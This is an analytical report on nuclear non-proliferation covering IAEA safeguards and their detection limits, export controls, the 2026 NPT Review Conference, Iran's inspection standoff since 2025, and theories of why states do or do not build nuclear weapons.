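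A country can have an agreement without being inspected. Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends many of the agreement's duties. The original version excused governments from sending the IAEA an initial list of their nuclear material and suspended the agency's right to inspect. The IAEA's board tightened the standard text in 2005, but 13 countries still had the old version in mid-2025. The agency no longer draws conclusions about whether those countries are complying.

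The nuclear-armed states accept much less. The five recognised ones volunteer civilian material and sites for inspection, while India, Israel and Pakistan have put specific civilian facilities under safeguards, as the Arms Control Association explains. These arrangements do not cover material in weapons programmes.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while they were checking the material it had declared. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, was the main response. It gives inspectors wider access to information and sites so they can look for undeclared activities, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021). Each state may decide whether to accept it. Once in force, it is a legal obligation, according to a 2021 IAEA resolution quoted by Hiroshima for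 Peace.

In mid-2025, 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol: 138 countries with comprehensive agreements, the five recognised nuclear powers and India. Most of the 47 without a protocol have hardly any nuclear industry, but the 47 also included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, describes the comprehensive agreement and the protocol together as the current standard for verification. By that standard, several of the countries where inspection matters most fall short without breaking any rule.

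### Export rules

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 48 members in 2025. Its guidelines cover equipment designed for nuclear use and "dual-use" goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Since 1992 the members have agreed not to sell specialised nuclear equipment to any country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states unless the IAEA safeguards all of that country's nuclear activities.

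These guidelines are a political promise rather than a treaty. Each government writes them into its own law and decides which licences to grant, and no court or inspector can overrule it. The members can also agree on exceptions. In 2008 they exempted India, although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had not put its military plants under inspection. Supporters were probably right that India would accept inspection at more of its civilian facilities, but the exemption probably also rewarded it for staying outside the treaty, as critics argued.

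A supplier has the most influence before it sells anything, because it can still make the buyer accept conditions. The United States has not fully used that influence in its nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. The deal allows inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Short notice makes declared plants harder to misuse but does not help inspectors find undeclared ones, which the Additional Protocol was meant to do. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the agreement to take effect in December 2026 despite criticism from non-proliferation experts and some Democrats in Congress.

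### Resolution 1540

A.Q. Khan's black-market network exposed a large gap in these rules. Libya violated the treaty by buying from Khan, but Pakistan had joined neither the treaty nor the suppliers' group, so it broke no commitment under either by failing to stop the sales.

The UN Security Council tried to close this gap in April 2004, soon after the network became public, by passing Resolution 1540 under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members without their consent. Governments must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use these weapons, and must account for related materials, physically protect them and control their export. The resolution defines a "non-state actor" as any person or body acting without a state's lawful authority,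 so an official who sold nuclear material privately would count as one.

A law against owning a nuclear bomb is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder, but it gives police grounds to arrest people who are still preparing and customs officers the power to stop a shipment. This fits Levi's argument for defences at every stage of a plot.

How well this works depends on each government. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" measures without defining them. A committee collects reports and arranges help for countries that want it, but it cannot inspect or punish anyone. More than 180 governments have reported at least once, which shows that they have laws but not that they enforce them. Where a government is corrupt or collapsing, no international body enforces the laws in its place.

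### Whether the controls explain why there are only nine

Many well-informed people once expected far more than nine nuclear-armed states. John Mueller collects some of their predictions in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 1958 the National Planning Association, an American research group, predicted a rapid rise in the number of nuclear powers by the mid-1960s. The novelist and scientist C.P. Snow expected China and "several other states" to have a stock of bombs within six years. John F. Kennedy thought ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964.

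China did test a bomb in October 1964, but it was only the fifth country to do so. Defenders of the treaty often cite the fears of the 1960s, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) does in calling the treaty's record "impressive". But the deadlines in these three predictions had passed before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the treaty cannot be the reason the predictions were wrong. Kennedy's 1963 warning that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers is a fairer test. By the end of that decade there were about seven.

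The spread of nuclear weapons slowed after 1968. Six countries built them in the 23 years before that, or about one every four years, counting Israel, which has never admitted having any. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built them in the 58 years since, or about one every 14 or 15 years. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, so nine countries now have them.

#### The case for the controls

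North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons and went on to build them. Supporters of the controls think no other member has done so partly because inspections let rivals reassure each other. A government that trusts its neighbour's promise has less reason to start a programme of its own, and one that cheats risks being caught.

Pressure from great powers did much to enforce the rules. In the mid-1970s the United States made South Korea give up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. In 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a research reactor after a Taiwanese nuclear official defected to the Americans. Both governments depended on the United States for their defence, so they could hardly refuse.

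The poor record of sanctions against nuclear programmes may understate how well they work. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of American sanctions mostly deters countries that depend on the United States, so these countries never start a programme. The countries that do start one, and are then sanctioned, have the least to lose. If he is right, counting only imposed sanctions misses most of the successes.

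The treaty has the opposite problem, because it may get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this and still found that countries that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than the count of nuclear powers, although no statistical adjustment can fully account for what a government privately wanted.

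#### The case for weak demand

Mueller thinks the number of nuclear-armed states stayed low mainly because the weapons are not worth having. Leaders who looked into getting them found them "dangerous, distasteful, costly, and likely to rile the neighbors". Canada could easily have built a bomb by the 1960s but never tried, and he considers it a better guide to how governments behave than the handful that did. He also doubts that the bomb brings much prestige. Germany and Japan became powerful through their economies, and he asks how much more status Japan would gain from nuclear weapons.

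In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans argues that few governments seek a bomb because the decision to build one takes a leader who combines intense fear of a foreign enemy with intense national pride, and such leaders are rare. In later work on badly managed programmes, he adds that many governments that did want a bomb were incapable of running the project.

Some of Mueller's examples are weaker than he suggests. He lists Italy among the countries that never considered nuclear weapons, but in 1957 and 1958 it discussed developing them jointly with France and West Germany. Germany and Japan have also relied on American nuclear protection, and an advocate of the controls would say that this is why they felt safe without a bomb. Mueller accepts that pressure from the nuclear powers accounts for some of the restraint.

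#### What would separate the two explanations

Hymans counted only 17 dedicated weapons projects, whereas Mueller writes that dozens of capable countries considered getting nuclear weapons, so most countries that held back did so before starting a project. Cabinet papers and interviews sometimes show whether a government dropped the idea because it saw no use for a bomb or because it feared the consequences of trying to get one, which a count of nuclear powers cannot show. The more often these sources record officials worrying about inspectors, sanctions or an angry ally, the stronger the case for the controls.

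Argentina and Brazil refused to join the treaty for decades, and both developed enrichment technology. They nevertheless moved away from building weapons as their rivalry eased, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other, and joined the treaty only later that decade. This sequence supports Mueller's view, though export restrictions had made both countries' nuclear work slower and more expensive.

Hymans found that later projects did worse, but stricter controls and worse management could each explain the decline. He divides the projects at 1970, when the treaty came into force, and export rules tightened soon afterwards. A better test is to compare projects that faced similar controls. Libya failed even with Khan's help, while South Africa succeeded under heavy international pressure. Management explains that difference better than export rules do, but this is only one pair of countries.

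Future events may show more clearly whether the treaty restrains countries. If Iran left and only its rivals then sought weapons, their fear of Iran would be enough to explain it. If countries far from the Middle East also began programmes, that would suggest the treaty had been holding them back. North Korea's withdrawal is a partial precedent. More than 20 years later, neither Japan nor South Korea has followed it, but both still have American protection.

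On present evidence, weak demand probably explains why most capable countries never tried to build nuclear weapons, and the controls made a difference among the few that were tempted. Because a single determined government could do enormous harm, rules that affect only a few governments may still matter a great deal if they affect the right ones. Mueller also suggests a practical step that the controls don't address. If countries seek nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, he writes, one way to discourage them is to stop threatening them.

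### The 2026 Review Conference

Treaty members meet about every five years to review how well it is working. At the latest conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026, they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it occupies. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

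Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported for the Arms Control Association, in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, that the main dispute this time was about Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which had been under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, saw no prospect of agreement and never put the text forward for adoption.

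The American representative accused Iran of holding the other members "hostage". Iran's representative replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a country without nuclear weapons and were now using the conference to distort the facts. Both had a point, since the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran had been bombed at sites it had opened to inspectors.

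The countries might have failed to agree even without Iran. Viet had already cut the text from 13 pages to eight and dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently to satisfy Russia. The five recognised nuclear powers, which disagreed on most subjects, worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. When the United States proposed keeping the paragraphs on how to improve future reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House and the UN's account.

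The conference's failure had no legal effect. Members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, so it does not need a successful conference to stay in force. A final document records political commitments and cannot amend the treaty. Safeguards agreements, export laws and Resolution 1540 also remain in force. After the conference closed, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the treaty's obligations were unchanged but urged members to take the three failures "very seriously".

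The members' losses were mostly political. According to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), the draft would have reaffirmed promises from 1995, 2000 and 2010. It would also have required the nuclear powers to discuss their national reports in person at the next conference, in 2031. The history is less alarming than Viet suggested in calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Only four of the 11 conferences have agreed on a full review of the treaty, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. South Africa, China and France all joined the treaty within two years of the 1990 failure.

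Nakamitsu warned the nuclear powers that if they neglect disarmament, they should not assume others will keep their promises. Many governments resent the bargain, especially since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. There is less evidence that this resentment leads them to build bombs. Dozens of countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and early 1980s, while the superpowers were enlarging their arsenals.

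A withdrawal would do far more legal damage than a failed conference. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement normally ends at the same time. In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the treaty, arguing that membership brought "nothing but losses" (John, 2026, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*). In November, the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass such a law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta.

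For now Iran remains a member of the treaty, and the IAEA's director general still calls access for inspectors its "legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but said it was committed to resuming its safeguards duties when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Because Iran is still in the treaty, other governments have a legal basis for demanding inspections, though they have not been able to make it comply.

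## Whether a secret programme would be seen in time

A right to inspect only helps if inspectors notice that something is wrong while governments still have time to respond. IAEA inspectors check whether a state's declared material is still where it should be, and look for material or plants that the state never declared. They are much better equipped for the first task.

### How the IAEA checks a state

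Inspectors start from the state's own accounts. Plant operators record the nuclear material that arrives, leaves and stays, the government reports the totals, and inspectors compare these records with what they find. At a power station, inspectors mostly count, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies. Their job is harder at plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, where they have to weigh the material and analyse samples.

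Inspectors leave behind seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved it. As long as both work, the agency has an unbroken record of where the material is and how much there is, known as continuity of knowledge. If the record breaks, inspectors can't rely on the old figures and have to find and measure the material again.

Inspectors look for undeclared work by wiping surfaces with cloths, which laboratories check for particles that nuclear work leaves behind. Analysts study satellite images, trade records and scientific papers for anything that does not fit the state's declaration. Member governments also pass on intelligence. The agency has no spies of its own, so it has to judge whether a tip is true and why a government is offering it. In March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, it told the UN Security Council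 that documents the United States had supplied about an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger were not authentic.

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

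### How much and how soon

The IAEA cannot expect to notice every missing gram, so it plans inspections around targets. Its unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For each type of material, the agency's safeguards glossary gives a significant quantity and a goal for how soon inspectors should detect that one has gone missing:

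| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

These are policy targets for planning inspections and do not describe what any particular weapon would need. An IAEA report (2025) mentions the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium because the agency had just reminded Iran of it by letter.

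The goals roughly follow the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into parts for a weapon. Even if inspectors raised the alarm on schedule, other governments might therefore have very little time to respond. Inspectors also hope that the risk of prompt detection will discourage a government from trying, which would be more useful than detecting the attempt.

### Why accounts alone are not enough

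When a plant measures its stock of nuclear material, the amount it finds almost never equals the amount in its books. Every measurement has some error, and small amounts stick to pipes or end up in waste. Accountants call the difference between the book amount and the measured amount "material unaccounted for". If a plant handled 1,000 kg of plutonium in a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity.

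In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai plant, which extracted plutonium from used fuel, had recorded 206 kg less plutonium than it should have over about 25 years. That was about 3 per cent of the total and more than 25 significant quantities. Officials later reduced the figure to 59 kg, mainly by improving their estimates of how much had gone into waste. Nobody concluded that anyone had taken the plutonium, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

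Inspectors have no perfect rule for judging discrepancies between a plant's recorded and measured nuclear material. Random measurement errors go in both directions, so an honest plant would show a shortfall about half the time. Inspectors who treated every shortfall as suspicious would constantly accuse honest operators, but if they ignored the smaller ones, they might miss a real loss. Better instruments and more frequent stocktaking reduce the problem, and cameras and seals provide evidence that doesn't depend on weighing the material. These measures don't help with material that a government never entered in the accounts.

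### What the agency can vouch for

The IAEA publishes its conclusions about the states it inspects in an annual Safeguards Statement. For 2024 it reached conclusions on 175 of 190 states. The other 15 still had the original small quantities protocol, which gives the agency too little information to reach a conclusion.

According to a breakdown of these figures by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, 75 states had an Additional Protocol and showed no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity. The inspectors concluded that all nuclear material in those states remained in peaceful use. Another 61 states also had a protocol, but the inspectors were still evaluating whether they had undeclared activities, so they concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful use. They reached the same limited conclusion about 31 states without a protocol. The remaining eight were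 the five recognised nuclear powers and three states outside the treaty, where the conclusions covered only what those governments had put under safeguards.

The agency gave its stronger assurance to about 41 per cent of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. Many of the others have hardly any nuclear industry, and the lack of this assurance is not evidence of cheating. But a favourable conclusion about declared material gives little reassurance about undeclared material, as the agency discovered in Iraq.

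### Six secret programmes

The dates in this table are approximate because some programmes grew out of civilian research. The delay runs from the start of the secret work to when inspectors or the public learned of it. Intelligence services sometimes suspected it earlier.

| Country | Secret work | What revealed it | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Weapons programme from the early 1980s | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | About 10 years | No weapon |
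| South Africa | Weapons programme from the 1970s | The president's announcement in 1993 | At least 15 years | Six weapons, already dismantled |
| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium from about 1989 | IAEA samples in 1992 | About 3 years | First nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya | Enrichment equipment from 1997 | American and British intelligence in 2003 | About 6 years | No weapon |
| Syria | Reactor from about 2001 | Foreign intelligence in 2007 | About 6 years | Israel destroyed the reactor |
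| Iran | Enrichment from the mid-1980s | An exiled opposition group in 2002 | About 17 years | No known weapon |

Iraq is the clearest failure of inspection. The IAEA had no complaint about the material Iraq had declared, and inspectors discovered the extent of the secret programme only after Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had given them much wider powers.

Other governments had early signs of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for a nuclear test, Moscow told Washington, and diplomatic pressure stopped the test. But the programme continued, and outsiders learned that South Africa had built six weapons only when President F.W. de Klerk announced that it had already dismantled them.

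North Korea is the only case in which IAEA inspectors found the decisive evidence themselves. The country accepted inspections in 1992, and within months the samples inspectors took did not match its account of how much plutonium it had extracted. This was the fastest discovery of the six, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Inspectors last worked there in 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* says the agency's tasks include being ready to return if North Korea asks.

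American and British intelligence services discovered Libya's purchases by penetrating A.Q. Khan's network. Intelligence also revealed Syria's reactor, which Israel bombed before it began operating. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

Iran's case continued after the exiles' announcement, and in 2019 the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared material and activities (IAEA, 2025). In May 2025 the agency concluded in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured secret programme that ended in the early 2000s, about 20 years before the report.

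In five of the six cases, outsiders found the programme before the country had a weapon. But detection took nine or ten years on average, and outsiders had much of that time only because the programmes progressed slowly. The early weapons projects that Hymans studied took about seven years. A government that worked as fast today might well finish before anyone had clear evidence.

There are reasons to expect better results now. None of these six countries had an Additional Protocol in force during its secret work, so we can learn little from their cases about how well inspections under the protocol work. South Korea's case is a small piece of evidence that the protocol helps. While preparing its first declaration under the protocol in 2004, the government admitted that its scientists had carried out undeclared experiments with small amounts of nuclear material. The government came forward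 rather than being caught by inspectors, but the new duty to declare more seems to have prompted the admission.

The list also includes only programmes that somebody eventually discovered, so it would omit a recent one that is still hidden. A large programme from the 1980s or 1990s is less likely to have stayed hidden, since retired staff, defectors and changes of government have had decades to reveal it.

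### A small group leaves fewer signs

Governments and inspectors have focused on the production of nuclear material because it usually requires large, visible plants. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that building the weapon itself is much harder to observe. (This is David Allison of Yale, not the Graham Allison who debated Mueller.) They are writing about governments, but the point applies even more strongly to a group with stolen material, which would have no production plant to find.

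The IAEA makes its agreements with governments and does not look for groups plotting to build a weapon without one. Less than a tenth of the world's weapons-usable material is under international inspection or monitoring. The first sign of a group's plot might be material missing from a store, and the people who run the store would have to notice the loss. An alarm or a guard could alert them immediately, but otherwise they might not find out until the next stocktaking or later. Monthly inspections designed to catch a government would therefore be a poor substitute for guards.

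People revealed several of the state programmes, and a small plot has fewer people who could reveal it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance each year of giving it away, on purpose or by accident. A programme with 1,000 such people would have almost no chance of staying secret for a year, but a group of five would have a 95 per cent chance.

Real groups are probably more likely to be detected than that. Police already watch many violent extremists, whereas employees of a national laboratory have a lawful reason to be there. A group also has to deal with outsiders to get its material, and some supposed sellers are police officers. But Aum Shinrikyo worked on weapons for years, with far more than five people, before the authorities acted. Detecting a small group in time therefore depends mainly on site security and police work, with little help from the IAEA.

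A leader who can already order a nuclear strike creates no new evidence at all until the order goes out.

### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog also built a model of how new technology, AI above all, might change a government's chances of hiding a programme. P stands for how good governments are at hiding and D for how good others are at finding. They set P at 20 and D at 50 in 2025, which gives the detectors a lead of 30 points. P then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because material and physics limit what even excellent technical advice can achieve:

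P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years and g sets the speed. Detection improves only in steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. Allison and Herzog chose steps because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis, as they did with the Additional Protocol after Iraq. The chance that others detect an attempt is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

The 0.1 is a floor, since some leak or lucky discovery is always possible. (An earlier equation in the paper has the sign reversed, which would make detection more likely as hiding improved. The version above fits the published results.)

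In the formula, the chance of detection falls steeply as the detectors lose their lead over the hiders. Detection is practically certain at the start and still about 98 per cent likely when the detectors lead by 10 points, but it is only 55 per cent likely when the two sides are level and 12 per cent likely when the hiders lead by 10. The year in which the hiders overtake the detectors therefore matters most.

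The model assumes that governments make a secret attempt about once every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. Once hiding a programme has become easier than finding one, about 90 per cent of attempts go undetected, so the expected number of undetected attempts rises by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year. If R is the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R).

| Scenario | Assumed doubling time for hiding technology | Hiding overtakes finding after | R | Chance of an undetected attempt in ten years |
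|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 16 per cent |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 23 per cent |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 33 per cent |

Even if hiding had the upper hand from the first day, R would be only 0.45 and the chance 36 per cent. Faster AI alone can therefore hardly raise the result above that of the fastest scenario. The model's most alarming figure, 76 per cent in the fastest scenario, comes from also assuming that governments become opportunistic and make up to four times as many attempts once they have a very large advantage. Under that assumption, the chance rises to 30 per cent in the middle scenario and stays at 16 per cent in the slowest.

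Allison and Herzog then test a "moonshot", in which governments make three larger improvements to detection and start within a year. This cuts the chance of an undetected attempt to less than 1 per cent in the slowest scenario and halves it to 12 per cent in the middle one. In the fastest scenario it makes almost no difference unless governments are opportunistic, in which case it lowers the chance from 76 to 59 per cent. They conclude that early investment works well against moderate progress, but that very fast progress would require controls on the technology or efforts to reduce governments' desire for a bomb.

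The success in the slowest scenario depends partly on the model ending after ten years. Its equations imply that hiding would overtake the improved detectors about four months later. The investment would still have given governments several years, which they could use to improve detection again.

None of the starting values was measured. Nobody knows whether detection should score 50 or how much a point should count, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking rather than a forecast. They compare their rate of attempts with the number of secret programmes uncovered since 1991, but that number leaves out the programmes nobody uncovered, which the model is supposed to count.

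The near-certain detection at the start is also hard to reconcile with the delays of three to 17 years in the six known cases. Each attempt in the model is either detected or undetected, with no delays, but a government that wants to prevent a bomb needs to know when detection comes. The model's percentages therefore deserve little weight, and they apply only to governments, not to lone actors or groups. The comparison between scenarios is more useful. It suggests that improving detection early matters more than making larger improvements later.

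The slowest scenario assumed that AI would level off at about the ability of capable graduate students. The 2026 AI systems that have solved open problems in physics and mathematics are already well beyond that. This makes 16 per cent a poor lower bound under the model's own assumptions, but it does not show that governments' ability to hide a programme is doubling every seven months. A government whose AI can solve equations still has an enrichment plant to hide, and analysts can also use AI to search satellite images and trade records.

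### Iran since June 2025

IAEA inspectors had followed Iran's declared enrichment closely for years. On 12 June 2025 Iran told them about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and they planned to inspect it the next day. Israel's bombing campaign, which the United States later joined, began that day and made the visit impossible, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, though diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel network that the bombing targeted.

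The uranium is a more urgent concern. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent. That contains at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, similarly warned that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but he added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran has not told the agency how much of the uranium survived or where it is.

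Iran has let no inspectors into the bombed sites since the attacks. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). But in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors inspected only the Bushehr power station, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Dunya News, 2026). The agency's guidelines say inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month, so by then they had missed about 17 checks.

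In 2026 it briefly looked as if inspectors might return. The United States and Iran, at war since February, signed an interim accord in June, and Grossi said it gave his inspectors access. Two days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to let them in, according to Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). In August the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation ruled out visits to the damaged sites until a procedure for wartime inspections was approved, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. In October Grossi again asked for immediate access at the UN Security Council, according to Al-Monitor.

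At the November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They argued that no technical obstacle prevented inspections, and that the agency had been without continuity of knowledge about the uranium for a year and a half. The United States had complained earlier, in its *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the board, that Iran had chosen to pass a law putting undue conditions on its cooperation.

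Iran says the attackers caused the problem. It told the board that countries that valued safeguards would never have bombed facilities under safeguards, and suggested that the attackers wanted inspections to gather intelligence for another attack. It also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Its ambassador said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

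Iran's fear is reasonable, because an inspection would establish how much uranium survived and where it was, and a government planning a new strike would badly want to know both. The reward suggests that American intelligence does not fully know either. But Iran's secrecy about earlier work gives other governments good reason not to take its word, and its fear does not require it to refuse every arrangement. The IAEA offered in 2025 to discuss inspection methods that took account of Iran's security concerns, and in November 2026 it suggested returning through "technical and gradual measures".

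The longer the gap lasts, the harder it will be to close. Grossi has said that on any visit, inspectors would first check whether the agency's seals are intact and whether anything is missing. Some uranium may be under rubble, and some containers may have broken. If inspectors could not account for a tenth of the stock, the shortfall would be about one significant quantity, and they might be unable to tell whether the bombing had buried it or somebody had taken it.

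## Whether an actor who has been detected can be stopped

After detecting a secret weapons programme, other governments still need a way to make its owner give it up, and they must be willing to accept the consequences of using it. IAEA inspectors caught North Korea sooner than anyone caught Iraq, South Africa, Libya, Syria or Iran, yet North Korea is the only one of the six known to have nuclear weapons today.

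### Why some governments failed and others got the bomb

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) argues that how a government pursues the bomb affects whether others can stop it. The book describes four strategies. "Sprinters" work openly and as fast as they can. "Hiders" work in secret because they expect other countries to attack or punish them. A government in "sheltered pursuit" has a powerful patron that tolerates its programme. "Hedgers" develop technology that would help them build a weapon later, but stop short of building one.

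At least 29 countries have made some effort to acquire nuclear weapons or the option of having them, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article about Narang's later book. Nineteen of them tried to build a bomb and ten succeeded. Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, a review of the book, gives the number of hiders as ten, which accounts for all 19:

| Strategy | Tried | Succeeded |
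|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | 6 | 6 (United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, France, China, India) |
| Sheltered pursuit | 3 | 3 (Israel, Pakistan, North Korea) |
| Hiding | 10 | 1 (South Africa) |

Sprinters succeeded because they were too large or too strong for anyone to stop without unacceptable losses. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the 1960s but decided against it. Patrons could have stopped the countries they sheltered but chose not to. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, for example, the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army more than it wanted to keep Pakistan from getting the bomb.

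Every sheltered country in the table got the bomb, but the label depends partly on the outcome. Taiwan and South Korea also relied on the United States, but they count as hiders because it made them stop. The table therefore shows that a country will probably get the bomb if its patron consents, but not how often patrons consent.

States that hid their nuclear weapons programmes nearly always failed, though not always because somebody stopped them. Libya, for example, had made little progress in 30 years when it gave up. The risk of discovery doesn't necessarily frighten leaders much either. Narang thinks they often expect to lose the programme but stay in power if they are caught, as Syria's Bashar al-Assad did for 17 years after Israel bombed his reactor.

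Narang's theory correctly predicts the strategy in more than 85 per cent of past cases, but he developed it knowing how those cases turned out. Switzer considers it a rule of thumb rather than a testable model. One of his objections is that Narang looks at whether a country has a formal alliance with a great power, when what matters is whether the country believes its ally would defend it.

In another review of Narang's *Seeking the Bomb*, Shaw (2022) draws two lessons for policy. Other governments can delay a country's programme to give politics time to change, and they can encourage disagreement inside the country about whether it should have a bomb. Sweden and Switzerland both pursued nuclear weapons until the late 1960s, and Switzer attributes their restraint to doubts at home rather than technical trouble or foreign pressure. But Narang has no general explanation of how such doubts arise,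 so it is hard to know how an outsider could create them.

### North Korea

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test 14 years after it was exposed. In 1992, the IAEA's samples contradicted North Korea's declaration. The country then refused further access and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended that decision. In the spring of 1994, it began removing used fuel from its reactor and could extract enough plutonium from that fuel for several weapons.

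The Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb the site. But North Korea had a lot of artillery within range of Seoul, the South Korean capital. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days, according to Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas*. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its reactor and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons material.

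The freeze lasted eight years. The United States was slow to deliver what it had promised, and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. When the Bush administration confronted it about the enrichment in 2002, the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty, extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel and tested its first device in October 2006. It has carried out five more tests since. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

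Narang thinks North Korea could not have built nuclear weapons without China. China disliked the programme but tolerated it because North Korea kept American and South Korean forces at a distance. China also supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel, which weakened other countries' sanctions. It voted for UN sanctions after the 2006 nuclear test but never pressed hard enough to threaten the North Korean government's survival.

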